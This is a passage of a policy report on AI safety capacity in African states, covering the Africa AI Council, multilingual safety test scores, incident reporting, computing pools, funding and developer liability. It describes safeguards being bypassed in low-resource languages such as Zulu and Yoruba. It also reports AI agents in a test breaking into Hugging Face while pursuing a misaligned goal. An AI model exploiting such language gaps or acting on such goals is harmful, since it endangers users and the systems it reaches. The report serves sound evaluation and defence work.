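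National governments face the same shortage. The Global Center on AI Governance reported that Kenya scored 4.68 out of 100 for government action in a 2024 index of responsible AI. Kenya has since published its strategy, but that does not by itself add staff. The AU leaves most of the implementation to its member states, so its plan will achieve least in the countries with the fewest officials.

### The Africa AI Council

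The Africa AI Council is supposed to coordinate much of this work. It belongs to Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 governments, along with companies and donors, and is separate from the Peace and Security Council. The Kigali signatories endorsed the AI council in April 2025. Smart Africa's board, chaired by Rwandan President Paul Kagame, formally established it that November, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025).

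The Africa AI Council is mandated to make strategic recommendations on spreading AI responsibly across the continent, but it cannot bind any government. When Smart Africa first endorsed the idea, the plan was for the council to coordinate computing power, data infrastructure, skills, commercial uses and policy, according to CIO Africa's *Smart Africa Endorses Africa AI Council*.

The Council has 15 members. Seven are ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe, and two of the seven represent low-income countries. The eight independent members include researchers, a journalist, managers from Google, Microsoft and the telecoms company Orange, and the Africa director of the Gates Foundation. The industry members bring useful knowledge, but if the Council ever advised governments on which frontier models to test, or how strictly, Google would be helping to write advice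 about its own products.

The Gates Foundation also provided start-up money for the Council's strategic plan. Qhala, a consultancy helping to set up the Council, raised the money, according to ITWeb Africa's *Smart Africa unveils the Africa AI Council*. The announcement of the Council's members mentions no budget and no contributions from African governments.

So far the Council has mostly worked on its own organisation. It first met in person in March 2026, alongside a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. In *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting*, Wolfenden (2026) reported progress on coordinated policies, training and partnerships but named no document or decision. On 1 December, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched a network of officials and experts to help the Council's working groups with specific problems. The announcement,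 as reported in Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026), gives no date for the first project.

The Council has six working groups, on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. None is devoted to safety, although *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) had proposed such a group before the Council was formed. The governance group could still take up the subject.

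Njaaga reports in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* that another body, the Africa Public Interest AI Council, is to advise governments on local languages, data ownership and risks to democracy. The AU has its own advisory group on AI and peace, and has promised an advisory board, an AI centre and a network of national centres. Dersso and Habu warn that the AU's many initiatives could produce conflicting policies. The initiatives would also compete for the same few people, since a ministry with one AI specialist cannot follow all of these bodies.

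### Whether frontier risk should come first

Africans in this debate disagree about what a government should do first when it can spare only one or two people, though few deny that frontier models are dangerous.

Liz Orembo, who sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, thinks international safety work focuses on the wrong risks. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) separates the risks of a model, such as its ability to help make a weapon, from the risks of using it in a particular country. A model can pass every frontier test and still do harm where officials use it to decide who gets welfare and nobody can appeal. Orembo also mentions credit scores that exclude informal workers and digital identity schemes that citizens cannot refuse.

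The best evidence for this view concerns languages and elections. The UN's Scientific Panel reported to the Geneva meeting that machines had mistranslated "antibiotics" as "insecticides", an error that could kill a patient. Iluobe and Selvan cite altered audio clips and automated accounts that inflamed ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election, and attempts to use generative AI to influence a presidential election in Ghana. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input* listed elections, deepfakes and the harassment of women among its priorities. Orembo's examples of credit and welfare systems are plausible but include no cases or numbers, so it is hard to tell how common such harms are.

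Orembo's argument about institutions is stronger. Many safety rules rely on companies publishing their test results and on journalists, courts and regulators acting on them. Where those institutions are weak, publishing the results has little effect. The Paris Call's public repository will also be of little use to a government that has nobody who can interpret the results.

Iluobe and Selvan quote the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who has said that Africa should not even talk about AI while people lack electricity. On this view, safety is a luxury for countries that have already met basic needs. Iluobe and Selvan reject this view, partly because AI is already causing harm and partly because choices about infrastructure and suppliers are hard to reverse.

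Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo argue that severe AI risks concern Africa because its states are weak. AI can help criminals, terrorists and foreign armies everywhere, but it does the most damage where governments are least prepared. They also point out that rivalry may push the leading AI powers to neglect safeguards that everyone else depends on. In the worst case they consider, advanced AI causes mass deaths or human extinction before Africa has seen the promised benefits.

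Their most concrete evidence is that users can get round a model's safeguards more easily in languages with little training data. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu, though a single model from 2023 is weak evidence about current ones. The gap in defences is better documented. Most low-income countries have no computer emergency response team. Frontier models also broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026, which makes loss of control much harder to dismiss as a distant worry.

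The claim that a catastrophe would hit Africa hardest is still a forecast. A pandemic or a wave of cyberattacks probably would, just as Ebola hit hardest in countries with few laboratories. But a country whose hospitals keep paper records has fewer systems for hackers to attack, and an AI system that escaped all human control would threaten rich and poor countries alike. A low-income government would not reduce the risk of losing control much by studying it, because the developers and the states that host them hold the means of preventing it.

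Some of the work serves both agendas. A tester who can check a model's medical advice in Amharic can also check whether the model refuses Amharic requests for help building a bomb. An emergency team that can trace a deepfake fraud has many of the skills needed to respond when an AI agent attacks a tax office. Orembo starts from opposite concerns to Wiaterek and colleagues, but both propose pooling scarce experts in a regional body. Orembo wants a safety institute that works through the AU, while Wiaterek and colleagues want the Africa AI Council to bring about a permanent task force.

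Iluobe and Selvan go further and call the trade-off between safety and innovation largely artificial. Language tests do avoid it, since they make a model both safer and more useful, but officials still have to choose how to use their time. If officials in the imaginary country of Oriba spend a week on an international text about loss of control, nobody checks the new patient records that week. Some tasks also do not overlap, since an unfair welfare decision calls for a lawyer and a court, while a test for biological weapons requires secrets that Oriba will never receive.

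A low-income government therefore has good reason to start with the shared work and leave the most specialised frontier tests to others. The AU has already promised a centre that could do much of this shared work. Both sides of the dispute could support the centre without giving up their priorities if it started by testing widely used models in a few major African languages, for both ordinary errors and failed safeguards.

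## Testing models and reporting incidents

Chatbots that handle dangerous requests safely in English often do worse in Amharic or Yoruba, so the AU's promised centre would find many problems if it began by testing models in African languages. Measuring the difference costs little if the team has native speakers and someone who can do the statistics. Handling incidents after a model is in use is harder for a poor country, because it requires an office with staff on duty at night and a contact abroad who responds.

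### Why a safe result in English may not hold elsewhere

Developers train a model to decline dangerous requests using examples, most of them in English. Some of this training carries over to other languages, but how much depends on how well the model handles them. If it handles a question in Oromo poorly, it may miss a harmful purpose and help, or refuse a harmless question about medicine because of one suspicious word. Many services add a filter, a second and usually smaller model that screens requests for danger, but the filter can have the same weakness.

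Safety also depends on where a model is used. Someone testing a medical assistant in a rich country can assume that a doctor will read its advice and the power will stay on. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 40% of health facilities have reliable electricity, as Ireri, Abungu and colleagues point out in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of what WHO considers necessary for universal coverage. A nurse with eighty patients waiting is less likely to catch a wrong dose. This is a practical concern because the Gates Foundation and OpenAI are spending $50 million to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

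### Scores in ten African languages

The fullest recent figures come from Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*. They prepared about 1,000 test requests in each of ten languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. An AI model drafted the requests from local scenarios, half of them harmful and half harmless, and three native speakers per language labelled each one. A second AI model, acting as judge, then scored how several chatbots answered in these languages and in English. The table gives a selection of the scores, out of 100:

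| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | 50.6 | 70.0 | 39.7 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
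| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The best commercial model scored two points lower outside English, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, scored 44 points lower. This is a problem for poor countries because small open-weight models are the ones a ministry can run on its own machines without a subscription or a steady internet connection.

Some of the low scores reflect unusable answers rather than dangerous help. Azime and colleagues found many answers too garbled or incomplete to help anyone. A careless test would count these as refusals, so a model can look safe in Wolof because it can barely write the language, and become more dangerous as its Wolof improves.

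The scores depend heavily on the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AI judges sometimes favour models from their own family, and Sol was marking another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers checked a sample by hand, but Luna's two-point gap still deserves more caution than the gaps of 40 points or more, which judge bias alone is unlikely to explain. A model's average can also hide a much lower score in one of the ten languages.

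Specialised filters also did badly. Nearly half scored 53 or less at sorting the African-language requests into safe and unsafe, when guessing would score about 50. Some missed harmful requests, and others flagged harmless ones.

The gap can be large in older models. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that three open-weight models refused many harmful requests in English but none in Yoruba. GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. But the gap is not inevitable, since Gemini 2.0 Flash understood Yoruba well and resisted most attacks in it.

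Governments have found smaller differences. In early 2025, AI safety institutes from eight countries and the EU tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Kiswahili. In every language, safety stayed within about 10–15% of the English result, as Vij, Chua and colleagues report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). In Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful answer. The differences may be smaller partly because both models are larger than most of the open-weight ones in the table, and because eight of the nine languages other than Kiswahili have far more text online than Oromo or Twi.

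### The case for Africa-centric evaluations

Language tests mostly catch ordinary failures. Ireri and colleagues argue that developers may also be missing ways that conditions in Africa could lead to disaster. They call a risk severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, cause hundreds of casualties within weeks, or cost a country 5% of its yearly economic output.

The economic threshold, 5% of a country's annual output, is the more original part. OpenAI and Anthropic define catastrophic damage as hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's annual output but 150% of Kenya's, so a disaster could ruin Kenya without reaching the companies' threshold. For São Tomé and Príncipe, the relative threshold is about $41 million. But a relative threshold is not always stricter than a fixed one. Kenya's is $6.5 billion, well above the $1 billion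 in California's and New York's frontier AI laws.

In their account, a disaster needs a source of danger, a weakness that lets it do damage, and people or systems exposed to it. The source may be the same everywhere while the other two differ. Three routes stand out in their examples:

- Someone uses a model to produce incitement fitted to local ethnic divisions. It can spread by radio and word of mouth, so it also reaches people who are offline and cannot easily check it.
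- A model helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and a country with few laboratories notices only when many people are already ill.
- An AI system gives bad instructions to a hospital or power network just as a lost connection prevents staff from overriding it, and the failure spreads to other services.

To qualify, the harm must also be sudden and must be something that would not have happened without frontier AI. Ireri and colleagues discuss loss of control separately. They conclude that models do not acquire the wrong goals in any way specific to Africa, since the mathematics of training is the same everywhere. Unfamiliar languages and conditions may just expose faults the models already had.

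They recommend cheap ways for poor countries to identify threats before testing for them. A team can start from past events, such as an earlier outbreak of mass violence, and ask what AI would have changed. It can also divide the forecasting between AI specialists, who estimate what a model will be able to do, and local health officials or conflict analysts, who estimate the consequences. Where the state is weak, the team should trace each point where a person is supposed to step in and ask what happens if nobody does. For the evaluations, the team could reuse free software such as Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute, and add local languages, power cuts and poor connections to the tasks.

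They write that a project needing 50 million tokens (the word fragments by which companies charge) could cost $6,000 a month at $10 per million, but at that price it would cost $500. Hardware is the larger barrier for teams that want to run models themselves. A machine for a mid-sized open-weight model costs $4,500 to $9,000, and a cluster for the largest models costs $40,000 to $300,000 or more. They suggest using small models for the first screening and sharing equipment between institutions. They also admit that their method does not cover entirely new kinds of harm, and that collecting local data takes time, so a carefully localised test may not be ready until after officials have bought the system.

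The paper gives no test results and no estimate of how likely any of the three routes is. Its requirement that AI be indispensable is also hard to apply to incitement. Radio broadcasts helped drive the genocide in Rwanda in 1994 without any AI, so an evaluator would struggle to show that a later massacre could not have happened without it. The requirement that harm be sudden excludes the slow harms, such as unfair welfare decisions, that Orembo thinks matter most. The argument still justifies adding African conditions to tests that developers already run, which costs little, but it is a weaker reason for a poor government to set up a separate programme on catastrophic risk.

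### The Scientific Panel's brief on capacity-building

The UN's Scientific Panel is more hopeful in its brief of 22 November 2026. A country can use existing AI systems, adapt openly available models or build its own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The Panel thinks narrow systems for particular tasks often make more sense than frontier models. Such systems have already brought documented benefits in health and farming, according to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

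The Panel considers good local data the most reusable investment a country can make, although it attracts the least money. With such data and rented computers, teams can adapt open models at modest cost. The brief also recommends working with native speakers to build test sets that cover dialects, and using them before a system enters public service. Rich governments often neglect such precautions. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that 83% of OECD members have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before use.

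Azime and colleagues' scores partly support this advice. The African adaptation of Qwen3.5 4B scored 51 for safety in African languages, compared with 36 for the original. But this is still far below the best commercial models, so a government that chooses the cheaper option has to do more testing. It could also add a filter, such as the one Azime and colleagues trained, which is small enough for modest hardware and performs about as well as filters up to 30 times its size.

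The Panel also suggests that countries can avoid many AI risks by following its advice. That is true of risks from a country's own systems, but the advice does not protect a tax office from a criminal who attacks it from abroad with someone else's model.

### A modest evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a university in the imaginary country of Oriba wants to know whether a popular chatbot helps fraudsters more readily in the main local language than in English. Millions of people in Oriba keep their savings in mobile-phone accounts, and the banks have few fraud investigators. Fraud is a real, local threat that a university can study safely, unlike biological weapons.

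The team asks the investigators which scams are common and writes 400 requests that a chatbot should refuse. It adds 100 harmless ones on similar subjects, such as how to recognise a scam, to detect a model that refuses everything. It writes each request from scratch in both languages because Vij and colleagues found literal translation inadequate. For example, English names left in a translated prompt can weaken the test.

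A programmer then sends all the requests to the chatbot and records the model's exact version, the settings and the date. Three native speakers who also know English independently label each answer as a proper refusal, an unsafe answer, a harmless answer or nonsense, and the majority label is used. Nonsense has its own label so that testers don't mistake a model that cannot write the language for a safe one.

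Say the chatbot gives unsafe answers to 20 of the 400 harmful requests in English (5%) and 40 in the local language (10%). To see whether chance could explain the gap, the team compares it with the standard error, which measures how much such a gap would typically vary from one set of requests to another:

√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400 + 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.0185

The gap of 5 percentage points is about 2.7 standard errors. If the model were equally safe in both languages, a gap this large would appear by chance less than once in a hundred tests. The true gap is probably between 1.4 and 8.6 percentage points, so the team can say that the model is less safe in the local language, but not that it is exactly twice as dangerous.

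The test gives weaker evidence about particular kinds of fraud. If the 400 requests are split evenly among four kinds, each has only 100, and the same gap within one kind is just 1.3 standard errors. The calculation also assumes that the requests are independent, but four versions of one scam give the team less information than four different scams.

Replacing the native speakers with an AI judge could ruin the result. Suppose the chatbot is equally safe in both languages, with a true rate of 5%, and the judge is perfect in English but wrongly marks 5% of the safe answers in the local language as unsafe. The measured rate there would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or nearly 10%, and the whole gap would come from the judge. In a later joint test by the safety institutes, automated judging was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who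 Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

Before publishing, the team sends its findings to the developer and gives it a fixed time to reply, perhaps 90 days. The team then publishes the rates, method, model version and uncertainty, but leaves out the requests that worked best. It also sends a one-page plain-language summary to the banks and the ministry.

A rough budget looks like this:

| What the team needs | Amount of work | Time or cost |
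|---|---|---|
| Researcher trained in statistics | Design, analysis and report | 2 months |
| Programmer | Setting up and running the test | 1 week |
| Fraud investigator | Advice on common scams | 3 days |
| Writers and translators | 500 requests at 10 minutes each | 83 hours |
| Three labellers | 1,000 answers at 2 minutes each | 100 hours in total |
| Access to the model | 1,000 answers of about 500 tokens, at $10 per million | $5 |

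Computing costs almost nothing, even if the local language needs several times as many tokens as English, as some African languages do. Nearly all the cost is skilled people's time. But the $5 pays for only one test of one model, and the developer may replace that model before the report comes out.

### Who controls the test

Oriba's university could do all this only because the company let it use the model. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and asked who designed each one and who controlled the computers, money and model access it needed. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for these resources were at most partly independent. This follows partly from the study's definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests.

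Only two projects reached a high level. Sunbird AI in Uganda, a low-income country, had a foundation grant and used about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips for one speech-recognition study. A South African team worked mostly on university machines with volunteer labellers and no outside funding. Both are encouraging, but neither was a safety test. None of the twelve projects had access to a commercial model before its release, so their findings could not affect the decision to release it.

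Kenya has gone furthest with safety tests. Its institute labelled Kiswahili answers in the joint test of early 2025, and wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation for the next one, on AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that the Kiswahili part of that test tried the agents with malicious users, with well-meaning users who gave unclear instructions, and with users whose innocent requests could cause damage if an agent was careless. But there is no record that Kenya ran the models in either exercise. Canada did not run them either, so poverty cannot be the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues want every participant in joint tests to have direct access to the models and lead at least one part, which would be a small concession for the richer institutes.

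### Recording an incident and passing it on

Evaluations are meant to find failures before they happen, and incident reports record those that do happen. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in a test that OpenAI had started broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Scientific Panel devoted its first brief to the case, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Bengio, its co-chair, said the case combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, all in a real system. Hugging Face had no part in the test, and a ministry in a poor country could be harmed in the same way.

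Suppose the next victim is Oriba's tax office. A national contact point would record when the break-in began, which systems and data it affected, and whether it was still going on. It would also record which AI model was involved, if anyone knew, and how sure they were. It would ask the tax office to save its computer logs before restarting any machines, because nobody could later establish what the agent did without those logs.

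Different recipients need different parts of this record. Other ministries with the same software need a warning within hours, in words an ordinary technician can act on. The developer needs the technical traces to block the account or repair the model. Other countries need to know the attack method but not the names of taxpayers. The contact point should therefore be able to send a short alert at once and a fuller report later, and to correct both.

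Each international channel for reporting incidents covers only part of the job. Computer emergency teams already exchange warnings through FIRST, their worldwide association, and AfricaCERT, a regional one. This is the most useful route for a break-in, provided the country has its own team with someone on duty. The OECD runs a public monitor that collects AI incidents from news reports, and the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, accepts submissions from anyone. Both help researchers see patterns, but neither can send help or make a company act. The incident reports required by the EU's AI Act go to regulators in Europe, so they are of little direct use to Oriba. The alert systems promised in the Paris Call do not exist yet.

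Legal thresholds can also exclude small countries. New York's law on frontier AI defines critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Ireri and colleagues. São Tomé's economy produces about $822 million a year, so an incident could destroy a year of its output and still fall short of the financial threshold.

### Missing reports and protection for those who make them

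A country with few reports may have few incidents or few people looking for them. If a country has 100 incidents and notices 5% of them, it can report only five. A neighbour with 40 incidents that notices half can report 20, and looks four times as dangerous. Monitors that rely on the press make the undercount worse, since a faulty benefits system in a provincial town in Chad rarely makes international news.

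Others keep quiet because reporting can harm them. A government may remember that other states banned flights from southern Africa after scientists there reported Omicron. A bank may fear that customers will leave. An official who reveals that the ministry's new system rejects valid claims may expose the minister who bought it to blame. Adan and colleagues note that outside researchers who test models risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, which has led to calls for a "safe harbour". A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a company's terms of use, not to punish testing done in good faith.

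Researchers need that promise in both places, because a company's permission does not stop a prosecutor from charging them under a broad computer-crime law. Employees need a confidential channel outside their own ministry and protection against dismissal. Aviation offers a model. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA instead of the regulator that licenses them, and a prompt report normally protects them from a penalty for an unintentional violation.

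States that report incidents need a different kind of protection. An alert system could keep the reporting country's name confidential while others repair the same fault, and its members could agree not to cut off a country's payments or online services just for reporting a problem. Technical help within a day or two would probably encourage reporting more than either promise, because it would give officials something to gain.

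### Which institutions can do the work

Few of these tasks need a rich government, but most need staff who stay in post. The table is a judgement about typical institutions, and individual ones will differ:

| Task | Low-income state | Regional centre | University | Fragile state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose local threats to test | yes | yes | yes | with outside help |
| Write and label requests in local languages | with a university | yes | yes | through speakers elsewhere |
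| Test a released model once | with a university | yes | yes | seldom |
| Repeat the tests for each new model | no | yes, with lasting funds | seldom | no |
| Test for help with biological weapons | no | no | no | no |
| Receive reports and pass on alerts | yes, with two or three staff | as a backup | no | not reliably |
| Investigate a serious break-in | with outside help | yes, with the right staff | sometimes | no |
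| Protect people who report | if the courts work | for its own sources | for its own researchers | no |

A low-income state should put the contact point first, because no one else can warn its ministries with the same authority. Universities are better placed to test models because they have linguists and students, and because a critical result from a university embarrasses the government less than one from a state agency. But a university project usually ends with its grant, so a regional centre, under the AU or another body, would have to repeat the tests whenever developers release new models. Only developers and a few well-equipped governments should test whether models can help with biological weapons.

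Countries labelled fragile differ in what they can do. Ethiopia was on the World Bank's last single list, yet a researcher from Addis Ababa University helped build the *AfriGuard* tests, and Ethiopians labelled the Amharic and Oromo requests. The last column describes a government that cannot pay its officials regularly or reach much of its territory. Such a government cannot keep a contact point open day and night, secure the evidence after an attack or credibly promise to protect an informant. It may itself be misusing the system. People there should be able to report directly to a regional centre, which could send alerts straight to hospitals, banks and telephone companies instead of waiting for a ministry to forward them.

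## What low-capacity states can gain from a safety regime

A national contact point is worth paying for only if it receives warnings in time and its staff can act on them. A safety regime could supply those warnings, along with test results, defensive tools, computing power and money. As of December 2026, most of these benefits either go to rich countries and large companies or are still proposals.

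### Warnings about new models and software flaws

Warning of a dangerous model is most useful before its release. If a new model is much better at finding software flaws, a central bank wants a few weeks to repair its systems before criminals can use the model. Developers learn of such capabilities first, followed by a few governments. An American executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse through which companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate repairs. Both arrangements are voluntary and serve American institutions. The Paris Call's promised alerts do not exist yet.

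Governments have good reason not to share everything, because a single leak among 190 of them would expose an unrepaired flaw to criminals. Poor countries are therefore unlikely to hear about a flaw before the repair is ready. Software makers already publish most repairs, but Oriba has no one to tell it which few of the month's repairs concern its tax office. Whoever did that would need a list of the software Oriba uses, which would also be useful to an attacker.

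Companies provide another kind of warning when they publish reports on how people misuse their models. Anthropic's September 2026 report described cyberattacks, surveillance and influence campaigns that used its model Claude. Its case studies included Kenya and four low-income countries (the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mali and Sudan), according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026). Such reports are free, but they come out after the abuse, and the company chooses what to include.

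### Test results for government buyers

A health ministry choosing a chatbot for its clinics needs to know how often it gives wrong advice in local languages, whether its safeguards work in those languages, and whether the company will change the model after the sale. Much of the available evidence comes from the sellers. According to The Next Web (2026), the Scientific Panel's first report noted that developers still run many safety assessments themselves and warned that poorer countries may be unable to inspect or audit the systems they depend on.

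Independent evaluators could supply better evidence. At a July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised, participants generally agreed that the world needs more than the AI safety institutes: it also needs independent evaluators and more data on how systems perform in real use. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had already proposed a global framework for evaluating frontier models, but the Geneva session did not adopt one.

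The cheapest gain for poor states is access to each other's test results. Once a university in one country has tested a product, neighbouring countries that buy the same version can use the findings for free until the developer replaces that version.

### AI tools for cyber defence

In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to search their own software for flaws. They found more than 10,000, and Anthropic expanded the programme in June, according to Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026).

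Poor countries benefit from Anthropic's Glasswing programme without joining it whenever a partner repairs software that they also use. But a government gets no such help with a tax system that a contractor built for it alone fifteen years ago. To check that system, the government or its contractor would need access to a capable model, and Anthropic decides whom to admit. Glasswing aims to protect the world's most important software, so a system that serves one small country is unlikely to be a priority. The government would also need people to make the repairs.

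Access to such tools can also end suddenly. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models were subject to export controls covering every location outside the United States and all foreigners inside it. Another company had claimed it could bypass Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic then withdrew Fable 5 altogether, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). A successor, Fable 5.2, is now publicly available, but an emergency team that had built its work around the earlier model would have lost it mid-year.

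Chinese models are the obvious substitute. CEPA, an American think tank, expected them to match Fable 5 within months and noted that American export controls cannot restrict them. It also warned that many have fewer safeguards. Weaker safeguards may help defenders run legitimate security tests that a stricter model would refuse, but they help attackers just as much.

### Shared regional computing

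Participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed that governments, companies and charities give every country a basic level of computing power through regional pools of GPUs, the chips that run most AI. So far this is only a proposal.

Only about 5% of African AI researchers can get the computing power they need, according to Okolo's *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa’s AI Future* (2026). About 1% have their own chips and 4% can pay for limited cloud access, while the rest depend on shared or free tools.

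Low-capacity states could afford a small pool of shared computing power. Suppose ten countries buy a $300,000 cluster, enough to test large open-weight models, and spend another $300,000 on electricity and two engineers over four years. Each country would pay $15,000 a year, about as much as Oriba spent on travel when it signed its declaration. A pool for training models or running public services would cost far more.

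The members would have to agree on where to put the machines, whose work goes first and whether health records may cross a border. The host needs reliable electricity and American permission to import the best chips, requirements that favour the region's richer countries. The host could also cut off its neighbours in a dispute. The pool would not help anyone inspect a commercial model, because the developer keeps the model on its own computers.

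### The proposed Global Fund

Governments want help with capacity more than they want safety rules. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations before the Geneva meeting. Most other groups ranked safety first. The UN's main response is a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, which its High-level Advisory Body recommended in 2024.

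The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sets out Guterres's design for a fund to build AI capacity. The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and spend it over two to four years, mainly in countries with almost no AI capacity. Donors, UN agencies and representatives of the recipients would sit on its steering committee, and independent experts would assess proposals. All contributions would be voluntary.

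The report counts 92 vulnerable countries (least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states). If the fund served all of them equally, each would get between $11 million and $33 million. Three extra people on Oriba's emergency team, at $30,000 a year each, would cost about $360,000 over four years, or about 3% of $11 million. But the report defines minimum AI capacity as skills, computing, data, models, a national strategy and international collaboration. Emergency response is not on that list, so a government that wanted the money for safety would have to argue for it.

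The fund has moved slowly. After the 2025 report, Guterres told governments that he would soon begin consultations on setting it up. In February 2026 he named a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News (2026). In July he was promising recommendations, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. The fund was still a proposal at the Bridgetown summit in November, and news reports from the summit mention no pledges.

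Donors are also cutting back. International Health Policies' *IHP News 898* (2026) reports that development aid fell by a record 23% in 2025 and that the UN expects its development agencies' revenue to fall 21% by 2027. The UN report presents the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria as a model. Sassmannshausen's *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director* (2026) puts that fund's current funding gap at $5.36 billion, nearly twice the AI fund's target.

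The UN report therefore considers other sources of money. One idea is for large technology platforms to donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion a year would require donations on $2 trillion to $10 trillion of transactions. The report cites an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but passengers could not opt out of it. Another idea is to borrow against donors' future payments, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does. This makes the money available sooner, but governments must first make binding pledges covering 10 to 20 years.

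Sceptical donors could cite the same report, which warns of duplicated administration, competition between funds and pilot projects that never grow. The UN already has a Digital Cooperation Fund with a section for AI governance. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme began implementing their "AI 10 Billion" initiative in October, starting with five countries, according to Whitehead's *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (2026). The best reply is that these efforts leave gaps. The report found that even if Africa's planned $60 billion fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from the international funding announced by then.

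The report also suggests paying countries when they reach agreed milestones. This protects donors' money, but a fragile state that loses its two trained officials would miss the milestone and then lose the grant that could have paid for their replacements.

### Making developers pay for damage

When asked at Bridgetown whether a frontier developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in Barbados, Mottley said yes. To collect the money, the bank would need a legal claim, evidence and a court that the developer has to obey.

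A contract helps only if the bank bought the service. Even then, standard terms usually cap what the seller owes and require disputes to be heard in the seller's home state, so the bank would have to negotiate better terms before signing. A bank that was never a customer would need a law in Barbados making the developer liable, preferably without requiring proof of negligence, because an outsider cannot easily find out how a company trained and supervised its agent. The law would also have to settle who pays when one company makes the model, another builds the agent and a third runs it. If an anonymous criminal runs a downloaded model, there may be nobody to sue.

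The bank would then have to show which model caused the damage. It would need its own computer logs and the developer's account records, so the law should require the developer to keep those records and hand them over. A court in Barbados could probably hear the case because the harm happened there. But the developer's assets are likely to be in the United States, where each state has its own rules on recognising foreign judgments. A court there may refuse to recognise the judgment if it thinks the Barbadian court had no authority over the company.

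Suppose the bank has a 50% chance of proving which model was responsible, a 50% chance of then winning, and a 40% chance of collecting after a win. Its chance of being paid is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10

If a case costs $1 million and the chance of recovering the loss is 10%, suing makes financial sense only for losses above $10 million. If the developer had to leave a deposit or buy insurance in Barbados, so that a winner could always collect, the chance would rise to 25% and the threshold would fall to $4 million.

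The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a deposit could help small victims more than a broad statement of liability. Barbados could require a deposit from companies that sell there, though some would leave such a small market. It would have no such leverage over a developer that sells nothing in Barbados and whose AI agent breaks in from abroad. For that case, Barbados needs either a large group of countries with the same rule or a law in the developer's own country, and the Paris Call provides neither.

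### Cutting off a model

Mottley also wants a state to be able to stop using a model in an emergency. She told the summit this should be a condition of sale: "what I'm buying from you, I'm capable of saying, that's it".

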